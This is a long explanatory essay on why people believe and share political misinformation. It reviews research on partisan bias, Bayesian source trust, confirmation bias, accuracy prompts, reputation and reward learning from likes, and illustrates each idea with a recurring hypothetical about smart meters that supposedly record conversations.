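This result shows that reflection helps, but it doesn't rule out partisan bias. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues point out in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* that the test could detect only a bias that grows with reasoning ability. If high and low scorers favour their own side equally, the high scorers will still do better overall. When they reanalysed the same data, people with higher scores were better at telling real headlines from fake ones. People at every level of reflection had a lower threshold for accepting headlines that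 favoured their side, and the size of this gap did not vary with reflection.

A larger analysis, *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), has since pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. Analytical thinkers were better at telling true from false, but their politics also had more effect on their threshold for calling a claim true. Pennycook and Rand had looked for this political effect in two studies and not found it, but the pooled data are better evidence. This doesn't mean that analytical people believe more falsehoods, because their greater ability to tell true from false works against that.

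Experiments that change how much people think have produced similar results. When Gawronski and his co-authors got participants to reflect more as they read, sensitivity rose but partisan bias did not fall. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, hurried participants were worse at telling true from false, but the difference between their thresholds for congenial and uncongenial headlines stayed the same. If Anna took another minute over the meter story, she would be more likely to notice a problem with it, but she would probably still believe it more readily than a story praising the company.

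### Motives and expectations

People might believe congenial claims more readily because they want them to be true or have learned to expect them to be. They might also say they believe something just to support their side. Researchers can test this by paying for accurate answers, which often reduced partisan bias considerably in earlier experiments with published statistics and debunked headlines. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, gave 1,344 Americans 20 politically sensitive statements and found that partisan belief in unfamiliar ones largely survived such incentives. Most of this belief therefore seems sincere.

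Separating motives from expectations is harder. If people protect cherished beliefs to feel good about themselves, a threat to their self-image should increase partisan bias. Gawronski and colleagues tested this and found no effect. More confident participants did show more partisan bias, which fits the theory that the bias comes from strong expectations, but this was only a correlation. Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 personality traits, some that should go with defensiveness, such as low self-esteem, and others that should go with strong or weak convictions, such as intellectual humility. None was reliably related to partisan bias across their two studies.

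If expectations are the cause, a partisan threshold may be the correct one. Suppose a reader expects a proportion π of some kind of headline to be true, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is then

$$c^{*} = -\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With a sensitivity of 1, Anna's thresholds of −0.5 and +0.5 are right for someone who expects 62 percent of the critical headlines and 38 percent of the flattering ones to be true. Her expectations were wrong, since half of each kind were true in the example, but nobody had told her the proportions. Her thresholds alone therefore can't show that she is irrational, which depends on whether she had good reasons for her expectations.

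### Two readers and one report

A similar difficulty arises when people decide how far to trust a source. Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the meters record conversations, and Ben thinks there is a 20 percent chance. Both then read on an unfamiliar website that the meters do record them. Each thinks the website is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable website gets such questions right 90 percent of the time, and an unreliable one would make this claim half the time, whether or not it is true.

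From Anna's point of view, the probability that a reliable website would publish the claim is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, compared with 0.5 for an unreliable one. By Bayes' rule, her trust in the website after reading the report should be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.74}{0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.60$$

For Ben, the probability that a reliable website would publish the claim is only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so his trust falls to 0.34. Neither has made a mistake, because when a stranger says something you have good reason to think false, that is evidence that the stranger is unreliable.

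The report should move both Anna and Ben towards the claim, although their trust in the website differs. Averaged over the two kinds of website, the report had a 70 percent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false. Each of them should multiply their odds that the claim is true by 7/3, which takes Anna from 80 to 90 percent and Ben from 20 to 37 percent. If they instead adjusted their trust first and then used the new figure to weigh the same report, they would wrongly count their prior beliefs twice and end up at about 92 and 30 percent.

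Different levels of trust can then create new disagreements. Suppose the website next claims that the company overcharges customers at night, which Anna and Ben had both thought as likely to be true as false. Anna should now be 74 percent sure of it and Ben 64 percent.

The effect of a bad source is also hard to undo. If Anna learns that the website is unreliable, she should go back to 80 percent on the meters, since the website's claim is not evidence either way. But she can do this only if she remembers how much of her confidence came from the website. If she remembers only that she is 90 percent sure, she will stay at 90. Brody and colleagues mention a theory by Pilgrim and others (2024) that derives confirmation bias from a shortcut of this kind, in which people treat their belief in a claim and their trust in its source as separate quantities. Brody's group finds the theory interesting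 but suspects that people take the shortcut only in some situations.

### Copies and selected reports

Suppose that three of Anna's friends each post a report that the meters record conversations. If the three authors investigated separately, and each report is as informative as the website's was, she should multiply her odds by 7/3 three times, but only once if all three copied the same website.

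Her friends may also have been selective about what they posted. Suppose ten people investigated separately, and her friends would share three supporting reports whenever at least three existed. At least three of the ten investigations would support the claim 99.8 percent of the time if it were true and 62 percent of the time if it were false, so seeing three supporting reports should multiply her odds that the claim is true by only about 1.6.

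| Origin of the three reports | Anna (80% before) | Ben (20% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate investigations, nothing left out | 98% | 76% |
| Copies of one report | 90% | 37% |
| Three supporting reports picked from ten | 87% | 29% |

Three separate investigations would be enough to convince even Ben, but a feed of like-minded friends is more likely to produce copies and selected reports than separate investigations. Like-minded people can still provide separate pieces of evidence, as two critics of the company would if each opened a different meter.

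People seem more inclined to believe a claim they have seen before, even though seeing it again gives them no new evidence. Batailler and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants judged headlines, some of which they had seen earlier in the study. Participants were more likely to call the repeated headlines true, whether those headlines were true or false.

### Defences of confirmation bias

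Several philosophers and scientists have argued that confirmation bias, or behaviour that looks like it, can be reasonable or useful. Each defence depends on conditions that a feed of like-minded sources may not meet.

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that people can rationally move further apart after seeing the same evidence, although Efstratiou and De Cristofaro write that rational accounts cannot explain this. If two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, it must push them the same way, as the website's report did. But they can move apart if they hold different beliefs about something else that affects what the evidence means.

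Suppose the energy regulator makes an unusually firm announcement that the meters cannot record speech. Anna and Ben agree that an independent regulator would announce this with probability 0.6 if the meters are harmless and 0.1 if they record. They also agree that a regulator under the company's control would do so with probability 0.3 if the meters are harmless, since there would be little to deny, and 0.8 if they record. But Anna is 90 percent sure that the company controls the regulator, and Ben is 90 percent sure that it doesn't. For Anna, the announcement is more than twice as likely if the meters record (0.73 against 0.33), so her confidence that they record rises from 80 to 90 percent. For Ben, it is less than a third as likely if they record (0.17 against 0.57), so his confidence falls from 20 to 7 percent.

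This defence works only if the background beliefs are reasonable. If Anna learned that the company controls the regulator from twenty posts that all repeat one rumour, she has counted the rumour too many times, and reasoning correctly from that belief won't fix the mistake. The defence may also explain why, in an experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues with 1,652 participants, conservatives who followed a Twitter account posting liberal content became more conservative. But the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes such backfire effects as fairly rare.

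Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) concerns ambiguous evidence, where the right response is unclear. In one of his examples, a word puzzle, a coin is tossed out of your sight. If it lands heads, you see letters that can be completed to make a word, such as T_B_E. If it lands tails, you see letters that can't. Finding a word proves that the coin landed heads. Failing to find one is some evidence for tails, but it is hard to know how much.

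Suppose you find the word half the time when there is one. You will then find a word in a quarter of all trials. In the rest, the chance of heads is one in three, but if you are unsure how good you are at such puzzles, you might say 40 percent. Your average confidence in heads is then ¼ × 100 + ¾ × 40 = 55 percent, although the coin is fair. Your guesses are still more accurate than if you had never looked for a word. Dorst argues that looking for flaws in an argument works in the same way. You can recognise a flaw when you find one, but if you find none, you can't be sure whether you missed it. It makes sense to look where you expect to find flaws, which is usually in arguments you disagree with. Each search can then make you more accurate about that argument, even though the searches together push you further towards what you already believe.

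A feed does supply ambiguous evidence, such as a photograph of a meter with no source. But Dorst's argument also depends on each search improving accuracy, which is doubtful if Anna takes her objections from her friends' comments without checking them. If twenty friends repeat the same objection to Ben's correction, she has found at most one flaw. Her friends also have no reason to look for flaws in the meter story, so everyone in the group may miss that the metal part is a clock crystal.

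Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Someone trying to persuade others does best to look for points in their own favour and let others find the objections. Mercier and Sperber also think people judge others' arguments more carefully than their own. If both premises are right, people who disagree but want the correct answer can divide the work efficiently, each making the best case for one side. Results on Wason's card puzzle, which requires people to look for evidence against a rule, support this. In a study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9 percent of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with about three-quarters of the groups that discussed it.

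This defence requires disagreement, and Mercier and Sperber themselves expected people who already agree to talk each other into more extreme positions. If ten of Anna's friends make the same argument against the company, nobody is arguing the other side. A comment from Ben could change that if Anna reads it and both of them care more about the answer than about winning. This defence is the most useful of the five for platform designers because it identifies what a like-minded feed lacks, which is people who argue the other side.

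Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor reached a similar conclusion using simulations in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024). Their simulated researchers choose between a familiar option and a new one that is slightly better. They try whichever they think is better and share the results. Without bias, everyone may abandon the new option after a few unlucky results, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. If researchers sometimes ignore results that don't fit their beliefs, some of them keep testing the new option, and the group more often finds the right answer. Moderate bias has this benefit, but a stronger form makes the group worse at learning.

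The benefit comes entirely from the extra tests. In the simulations, every shared result is based on a new set of trials. Anna's friends don't open any meters, so their stubbornness produces more copied posts but no new data. The defence might apply to a forum where electricians examine different meters and report all their results, including those that don't fit their beliefs.

Brody and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim, that confirmation bias has an evolutionary advantage. In their model, a reader does best by leaning towards newspapers that share the reader's views. A reader who chooses the best newspaper each time needs to remember only the latest answer, because the choice of newspaper already reflects everything learned before. Errors also quickly become rarer. With the paper's illustrative settings, an undecided reader who chooses this way would pick the wrong hypothesis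 31 percent of the time after one newspaper and 5 percent after ten. But a reader who stayed with the neutral newspaper would still be wrong only about 11 percent of the time after ten issues.

The model assumes that each newspaper provides new information, made up of a signal about the truth and unbiased noise. Ten posts of the same photograph don't do this. The model also assumes that no source sets out to deceive, which Brody and colleagues say may be reasonable in physical science but not always in social matters. They warn that someone who understood a reader's bias could use it to push the reader's beliefs in any direction. Whoever drew the red circle around the clock crystal may have been using the bias of people like Anna in this way.

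## Deciding what to share

Anna believes the meter story, but she may keep it to herself, for instance because her boss follows her account. Ben thinks it is false but could still share it to mock it. When researchers ask people whether they believe a story and whether they would share it, the two answers often differ, and researchers have long disagreed about why.

### The gap between belief and sharing

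In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans 36 headlines from social media. Half were true, and half favoured each party. Some participants, chosen at random, judged whether each headline was accurate. The others said whether they would consider sharing it.

| Difference in "yes" answers | Is it accurate? | Would you share it? |
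|---|---|---|
| True headlines over false ones | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Headlines favouring one's own party over the rest | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

Participants could tell true headlines from false ones when asked to, but whether a headline was true hardly affected whether they would share it. One false headline announced the arrest of 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 16 percent of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51 percent would consider sharing it.

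Thinking about whether to share a headline may also make people worse at judging whether it is true. The World Economic Forum's *The Impulse to Share Lowers Our Ability to Spot Fake News* describes an MIT study of more than 3,000 social media users, who were 35 percent worse at telling true headlines from false ones if the researchers first asked whether they would share them.

Belief still makes some difference to what people share. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, Chinese readers were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had wrongly judged it true. But they judged each claim before deciding whether to share it, which may have made them think about accuracy more than they would when scrolling through a feed.

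### Inattention and accuracy prompts

Pennycook and colleagues compare three explanations for why people share false headlines. People may believe them (confusion), care about something else more than accuracy (preference), or not think about accuracy at the time (inattention). The researchers favour inattention, partly because participants who were asked how important it was to share only accurate news most often answered "extremely important".

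To estimate how much each cause contributed, the researchers had some participants in a further experiment rate each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. These participants shared 51 percent fewer false headlines than the control group, a difference the researchers attribute to inattention. False headlines that participants rated accurate and shared equaled another 33 percent of the control group's total, which the researchers count as confusion. The last 16 percent were false headlines that participants shared after rating them inaccurate, which they count as preference.

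The 51 percent attributed to inattention probably includes other causes. Someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it. The figure for confusion may also include some partisanship, since people more readily believe falsehoods that suit their politics.

In a milder treatment, called an accuracy prompt, people rate the accuracy of a single unrelated headline before they decide what to share. In two of the experiments, this at least doubled the difference between participants' willingness to share true and false headlines. Rating how funny a headline was had no such effect. The prompt worked best on the headlines that looked least plausible, as one would expect if it gets people to use knowledge they already have.

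The researchers then tried a prompt on Twitter. They sent private messages to 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers consider untrustworthy, and asked each user to rate one non-political headline. They sent the messages on random dates so that they could compare users who had just received one with users still waiting. Fact-checkers had scored news sites for trustworthiness from 0 to 1, with Breitbart at 0.16 and the *New York Times* at 0.93. In the day after the message, the average score of the sites that users linked to rose by 0.007 from 0.34, an increase of 2 percent, or about 5 percent if one leaves out days when a user would not have posted anyway. The improvement came from retweets without comment, which presumably take less thought than writing a post. The average increase may understate the effect on people who read the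 message, since the researchers could not tell who did.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled the 20 relevant experiments their group completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines from about 34 to 31 and left true ones at about 40. This increased discernment, the difference between true and false headlines, by 72 percent. The percentage is large mainly because the difference was only about five points to begin with. Combining several prompts seemed to work about twice as well as using one.

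Results from other groups are weaker. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated one of the experiments in 2021 and found no significant effect at first, then a small one after they recruited more participants. In *Trust issues*, a study of younger and older adolescents, a prompt improved what the older group shared but didn't affect which websites either group trusted. A single prompt therefore seems to have a real but small effect, reducing people's willingness to share false headlines by perhaps a tenth. Having people rate every headline reduced it by half, but few people would use a platform that required this.

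### Choosing how closely to look

Danenberg and Fudenberg (2026), in *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)*, treat attention as a choice to explain how people can value accuracy yet pay so little attention to it. In their model, a user comes across a random story, sees how interesting it is, decides how closely to check it, and then shares it or moves on. Sharing adds copies of the story to the platform, so each user's decision slightly changes what later users see.

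Attention, *a*, runs from 0 to 1 and costs the user $\beta a^2$ in effort. True stories always pass the check, and a false one passes with probability $\theta(1-a)$, where θ is its credibility. Sharing a mildly interesting story is worth 1 if it is true and $1-\mu$ if it is false. A very interesting story is worth an extra λ either way. If *q* is the chance that a mildly interesting story is false, a user who shares whatever passes the check should choose

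$$a^{*} = \frac{q\,\theta\,(\mu-1)}{2\beta}$$

For a very interesting story, λ is also subtracted inside the brackets, because the pleasure of sharing it makes up for part of the loss if it is false.

Suppose θ is 0.8, μ is 3, β is 1 and λ is 0.5. If 10 percent of mildly interesting stories are false, the best level of attention is 0.08, and 74 percent of the false ones pass. If 30 percent are false, the best level rises to 0.24, and 61 percent pass. If more than about 43 percent are false, sharing is not worth the risk, and the user ignores such stories. For a very interesting story with a 30 percent chance of being false, the best level is only 0.18.

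Paying little attention can therefore be sensible when most stories are true. Measures against false news can also backfire, because users check less when false stories become less credible, and the proportion of false stories on the platform can then rise. Danenberg and Fudenberg warn that fact-checking a small share of stories may be worse than fact-checking none, because users then trust stories without a warning more. Letting each user reach more people increases the proportion of true stories, as long as users are more likely to share a true story than a false one.

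The model doesn't include political loyalties, but λ could stand for how welcome a story is to a particular user. Anna would then check the meter story less carefully because she likes what it says and would enjoy sharing it. The model also assumes that users know how common false stories are and choose the best level of attention accordingly. A reminder that accuracy matters wouldn't help such users, but accuracy prompts have had modest success, which suggests that real users choose less deliberately.

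### Hostility towards the other party

Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing*, attribute the sharing of false news to partisan hostility rather than ignorance or carelessness. They surveyed more than 2,300 American Twitter users, linked the answers to what they had shared, and analysed the sentiment of over 500,000 headlines. People who said they hated their political opponents were the most likely to share false news, and they picked stories useful for attacking them. The same motives predicted who shared partisan stories from reliable outlets. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) similarly reports that posts about political opponents were much more likely to be shared than other posts.

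These are correlations, and Osmundsen's team told PsyPost, in *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter*, that they were reluctant to make strong causal claims. Some people may share more false news partly because they see more of it. According to Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, users who mostly followed pro-Republican accounts had a substantially higher ratio of fake to mainstream news in their feeds than users connected mostly to Democrats.

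In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues tested whether hostility toward the other party causes people to share false news. In their experiment, 785 Americans who share political news played a two-round game in which a supposed supporter of the other party decided how much money to give them. The other player was fictional and gave either $8 in both rounds or nothing in either. Participants then said how likely they were to share true and false headlines.

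The generous opponent improved participants' feelings towards the other party relative to their own, but did not measurably change what they would share. Willingness to share false headlines rose by 0.12 points on a six-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.28. The game narrowed the gap in feelings by only 0.15 standard deviations, but if the effect on sharing grows in proportion, narrowing the gap by a full standard deviation would lower false sharing by at most about a third of a point (0.05 ÷ 0.15). Hostility could still affect sharing, but probably much less than Osmundsen and colleagues' correlations suggest.

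Participants were also about one point more willing to share congenial headlines than uncongenial ones, whether the headlines were true or false. This preference was about the same size after the generous game. People can evidently prefer stories that help their own side without being driven by hatred of the other side. An accuracy prompt in the same experiment raised discernment by 0.14 points, but this effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

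### Reputation and audience

Few people share false news. In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, Marie and Petersen (2025) found that 77 percent of 1,308 American Twitter users had shared no links to the political news sites on the study's lists. The users shared 43 times as many links to real news sites as to sites known for false stories.

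Concern for reputation may be one reason few people share false stories. In *Why do so few people share fake news?*, Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (2020) ran four experiments with 3,656 participants and found that people lose trust in a source that shares a false story, even if the story suits their politics. A source lost more trust from one false story among true ones than it gained from one true story among false ones. Most participants said they would want to be paid to share a false story, especially if their reputation was at stake.

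This deterrent works only if the audience recognises the story as false. Most of Anna's friends distrust the power company, so they may think better of her for sharing the meter story. *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which people with unreliable sources learn from likes and negative comments to stop sharing. But in the same model, false news spreads more when people care about their reputation than when they care about accuracy.

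Accuracy prompts may work partly through reputation. *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) compared several measures on Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections, including fact-checks, an extra click to confirm, and a message that made users aware of misinformation. The message worked best, reducing sharing of false stories and increasing sharing of true ones. The researchers then fitted a model in which people share to persuade others, to show their partisan loyalty and to protect their reputation. They estimated that the measures worked by reminding users of their reputation or by making sharing take more effort, and that changes in how true a story seemed had almost no effect, even for fact-checks. These estimates depend on the model, but they offer a different explanation for Pennycook's results, which is that a reminder about accuracy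 makes people think about how they will look to others.

Marie and Petersen tested several of these motives together. They asked 1,637 Democrats and Republicans to imagine a hobby group on Facebook whose members were political allies, opponents or a mixture, and to say which of 16 stories they would share there and why. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to share congenial stories with allies than with opponents. The difference was 10 points for false stories that did not attack the other party, and 6 points for false stories that did.

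Asked for their reasons, participants put most weight on the story being true, affirming their moral convictions or needing a fact-check. On average, they did not agree that they wanted to be liked or to mobilise the group. But the desire to be liked was a stronger motive among allies than among opponents, while belief in a story was an equally strong reason in both groups. Since the audience also changed what people shared, they probably underestimate how much approval matters to them. The instructions may have exaggerated the effect, however, because they said that group members praised those who agreed with them and could be mean to others. (Likes can also turn sharing into a habit, as Popular Science's *The real reason people share so much fake news on social media* describes, and groups may punish members who fail to share what the others do.)

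### Selective sharing of fact-checks

Partisan sharing can mislead people even when every item is true. Jieun Shin and Kjerstin Thorson (2017), in *Partisan Selective Sharing*, studied how Twitter users shared fact-checks during the 2012 American presidential campaign. Partisans mostly shared fact-checks that made their own candidate look good or the opponent look bad, so their followers saw a one-sided selection.

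Suppose fact-checkers find ten false statements by each of two candidates, and each candidate's supporters share only the fact-checks of the other candidate. Anyone who follows just one group will conclude that only one candidate lies. An accuracy prompt cannot correct this, because every fact-check they share is accurate. Anna could likewise share a real ruling that the power company overcharged customers and ignore another that cleared it of spying.

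The same motive can be useful, since someone has to check claims. Martel (2024), in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, argues that political motivation may be what gets ordinary users to write many high-quality fact-checks. Ben's good opinion of the company gives him a reason to write a correction.

### How much congeniality explains

In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, participants were 19 points more likely to consider sharing headlines that favoured their party. The one-point difference in Calianos and colleagues' experiment would be about 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100. By comparison, an accuracy prompt lowers the sharing of false headlines by about three points.

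Belief explains only part of the effect of congeniality on sharing. Pennycook's participants rated congenial headlines as accurate 10 points more often, so belief would explain about half of the 19-point effect if people shared every additional headline they believed. But truth raised accuracy ratings by 56 points and sharing by only 6, so roughly a tenth of a difference in belief seems to carry over into sharing. At that rate, belief would explain just one point. The real figure is probably higher, because false headlines may be more striking than true ones, which would hide some of the effect of belief on sharing.

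The audience seems to matter more. Marie and Petersen's participants preferred to share congenial stories by 17 points on average, and this preference was 11 points larger when they shared with allies than with opponents. If the preference in the mixed group fell midway, it was about 22 points with allies and 11 with opponents, so about half of the preference with allies would depend on the audience.

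Congeniality is harder to separate from inattention, because a person may want to share a story for its politics and also fail to consider whether it is true. Accuracy prompts had a larger effect on congenial headlines than on uncongenial ones, which suggests that inattention matters most for stories people already want to share. The 16 percent that Pennycook and colleagues attribute to preference therefore understates the role of partisanship, since it covers only headlines that people had just called inaccurate. This may also be why an analysis cited in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* found that partisan motivation was the best single explanation for sharing misinformation.

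Congeniality appears to have the largest measured effect on which political stories people are willing to share, while attention and reputation affect whether they hold back the false ones. Most of this evidence concerns American partisans and what they say they would share, which predicts actual sharing only moderately well (Marie and Petersen cite a correlation of 0.44). A reminder about accuracy could stop someone who likes the meter story but doubts it, though probably not Anna, who believes it and whose friends are likely to approve.

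## How other people's reactions steer sharing and tagging

After Anna shares the meter story, approval can change what she posts next, and repeated exposure can change whether her friends share it too, regardless of whether the story is true.

### Learning from likes

Psychologists often describe learning from rewards with a simple rule. Let V be the number of likes Anna expects when she criticises the power company, and R the number she gets. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is how strongly she reacts to the difference. After each post,

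$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(R - V)$$

The difference R − V is called the prediction error. Suppose Anna expects 10 likes at first and has a learning rate of 0.3.

| Post | Likes expected (V) | Likes received (R) | Prediction error | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 30 | +20 | 16 |
| Second | 16 | 30 | +14 | 20.2 |
| Third | 20.2 | 6 | −14.2 | 15.9 |

The second post gets as many likes as the first but changes her expectation less, because she is less surprised. If every post got 30 likes, V would approach 30 and stay there. The rule does not depend on whether a post is true. If Ben expects 10 likes for his correction and gets 2 because the audience is mostly Anna's friends, his expectation falls to 7.6, even though his correction is right.

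Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, extended this kind of learning to the question of when people post. They borrowed a theory of how often a rat presses a lever for food. Posting again quickly takes more effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. In a simple version, a gap of τ days between posts costs C/τ in effort and R̄τ in missed likes, where R̄ is the average reward per day. The total cost is lowest at

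$$\tau^{*} = \sqrt{C/\bar{R}}$$

Four times as many likes per day should therefore halve the gap between posts. In the model, users adjust both their estimate of R̄ and their posting gap a little after each prediction error, rather than calculating the gap directly.

The researchers fitted the model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. The model explained the timing of posts better than a fixed posting rate did for about 70 percent of the Instagram users. Their gaps between posts were about 18 percent (eight hours) shorter when their recent rewards were high than when they were low. A 1 percent rise in the reward rate went with a 0.34 percent shorter gap, while the square-root formula predicts about 0.5 percent. People therefore seem to respond somewhat less strongly than an ideal reward-seeker would.

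These data can't fully separate the effect of likes from that of shared interests. If the power company raises its prices, Anna will have more to post about and her like-minded friends will be more inclined to like it, even if their likes have no effect on her. Lindström and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that appeared to come from other users but were set by the researchers. People waited 10.9 percent longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19. Shared interests can't explain this difference, but the experiment measured only how often people posted. To steer Anna towards stories about spying meters, likes would also have to affect what she posts.

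### Learning to express outrage

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested whether approval changes what users post. They trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. After adjusting for how much a user tweeted and for feedback on the user's other tweets, they found that users expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the day after their outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual. The effect is small for one day, but it could add up for users who often get far more approval than they expect.

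Brady and colleagues found that unexpectedly high approval predicted more outrage in both groups they studied, but unexpectedly low approval predicted less outrage in only one. They suggest this may be because platforms display likes prominently, whereas users have to notice that likes are missing. Anna's disappointing third post may therefore affect her less than the rule implies, in which case her expectations would drift upwards if her likes varied a lot from post to post.

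Users also expressed more outrage when their Twitter networks were more politically extreme, even after the researchers accounted for the users' own politics. Brady and colleagues call this norm learning, meaning that people copy what seems normal in their network. Likes had less effect in the more extreme networks, perhaps because users there had already learned from their feeds what others would approve of. But the researchers note that outraged people may choose to follow extreme accounts in the first place, so the Twitter data can't separate norm learning from homophily.

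They then ran two experiments with 240 participants in total, randomly assigning each to a feed of 12 tweets from a supposed new network. Either three-quarters of the tweets in the feed expressed outrage or none did. Participants then chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet 30 times, trying to collect as many likes as possible. Those who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet on their first choice by odds of about five to one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and both groups chose them more often as the task went on. This shows that people can learn both from what others post and from likes, even when neither comes from similar friends. It doesn't show how much people care about likes in ordinary life, because the researchers gave participants a reason to pursue likes.

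### The first vote

Likes also don't reliably show what an audience thinks of a post, because early votes affect later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's *Social influence bias* (2013) reports an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. The site resembled Reddit, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave 101,281 comments a false upvote, a false downvote or no extra vote. A high score normally reflects both quality and imitation, but random assignment made the comments in each group equally good on average.

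A false upvote raised the likelihood of further upvotes by 32 percent and the comment's final score by 25 percent on average. Readers tended to correct a false downvote by voting the comment up. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning the final score depends on the order of events as well as on the comment.

Because the votes were random, similarity between friends can't explain the difference. But the votes don't show how much each reader's opinion changed, since some of the extra upvotes came from people who would otherwise not have voted. The size of the effect depended on the topic and on whether readers regarded the comment's author as a friend or an enemy. On Anna's feed, the first people to react are likely to be friends who share her distrust of the company. Their likes could make the story look popular to people with no view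 on the meters, and the larger total then encourages Anna to post similar stories.

### Sharing from habit

Rewards can also produce habits, which people repeat without much thought about the result. Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, ran four studies with 2,476 Facebook users. They measured habit mainly by asking participants how strongly they agreed that, for example, they share news without thinking. Participants then saw 16 headlines and decided which to share. In the second study, half the headlines were true.

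| Sharing habit | True headlines shared | False headlines shared | Difference | False headlines as a proportion of all shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 42% | 26% | 16 points | 38% |
| Weak | 13% | 3% | 10 points | 19% |

Ceylan and colleagues describe habitual sharers as less discerning, which is correct for the odds ratios they use. By the percentage-point difference between true and false headlines shared, habitual sharers were slightly more discerning in this study, though less discerning in the first one. They still shared almost nine times as many false headlines as people with weak habits. The 15 percent of participants with the strongest habits accounted for 30 to 39 percent of the false headlines shared, depending on the study and the measure of habit.

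Rating every headline's accuracy before sharing anything lowered the sharing of false headlines from 13 to 9 percent overall. It did not make participants with strong habits more discerning than others, and they still shared many more false headlines.

Habit also weakens the link between sharing and confirmation bias. In the third study, where all the headlines were true but favoured one side, people with strong sharing habits shared 45 percent of the congenial headlines and 16 percent of the uncongenial ones. People with weak habits shared 21 and 3 percent. Uncongenial headlines therefore made up about a quarter of what people with strong habits shared, but only an eighth of what the others shared. If Anna shares most of what she sees, she may even share Ben's correction.

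It is hard to tell how automatic this sharing is. Participants with stronger habits also said they cared more about attracting attention, so some of them may share a lot because they enjoy the response. These first three studies have no data on participants' friends, so it is unclear whether someone acquired the habit through years of likes or enjoys news and has friends who enjoy it too.

### Rewarding accuracy

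If approval can teach people to share without regard to truth, a different reward might teach them to consider it. In their fourth study, Ceylan and colleagues gave some participants points for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones. Others earned points for the reverse, and a control group earned none. After 80 headlines the points stopped, and everyone chose which of 16 new headlines to share, as they normally would.

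| Training | True headlines shared afterwards | False headlines shared afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Points for accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| No points | 40% | 24% |
| Points for inaccuracy | 54% | 33% |

Accuracy training widened the gap in sharing between true and false headlines from 16 percentage points to 42, but entirely by making people share more true ones. On a platform, it would make false news a smaller proportion of what people share without reducing the amount. Participants could also tell from the points awarded in training which of those headlines were true, so some may have become better at recognising true news rather than forming a new habit.

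*Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (2023) reports six experiments, with 951 participants, in which social rewards and punishments depended on whether a post was true. These incentives led participants to share considerably more true posts relative to false ones. The researchers also fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to decide whether to share a post. Participants seemed to give more weight to evidence that helped them tell true posts from false ones.

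Some platforms pay users in digital tokens for the reactions their posts attract. In a 2023 experiment, *Tokenization of social media engagements*, such payments made people about nine percentage points more willing to share misinformation. When people could also lose tokens for sharing misinformation, the increase was still about four points.

In all these accuracy experiments, the researchers knew which posts were true. Most of Anna's friends would reward the meter story as accurate, so a platform that wants to reward accuracy needs judges who don't all share her beliefs.

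### When one exposure is not enough

In a complex contagion, where exposure from one contact isn't enough, the pattern of friendships can determine whether an item spreads at all.

Suppose 1,000 people, numbered in order, stand in a circle, and each is friends with the two nearest people on each side. Persons 1 and 2 share a story that the others will share only after two friends have done so. Person 3 is friends with both, so shares it in the first round. Person 4 is friends with 2 and 3, and shares it in the next round. The story spreads the same way in the other direction, so it gains two people per round and reaches everyone after 499 rounds.

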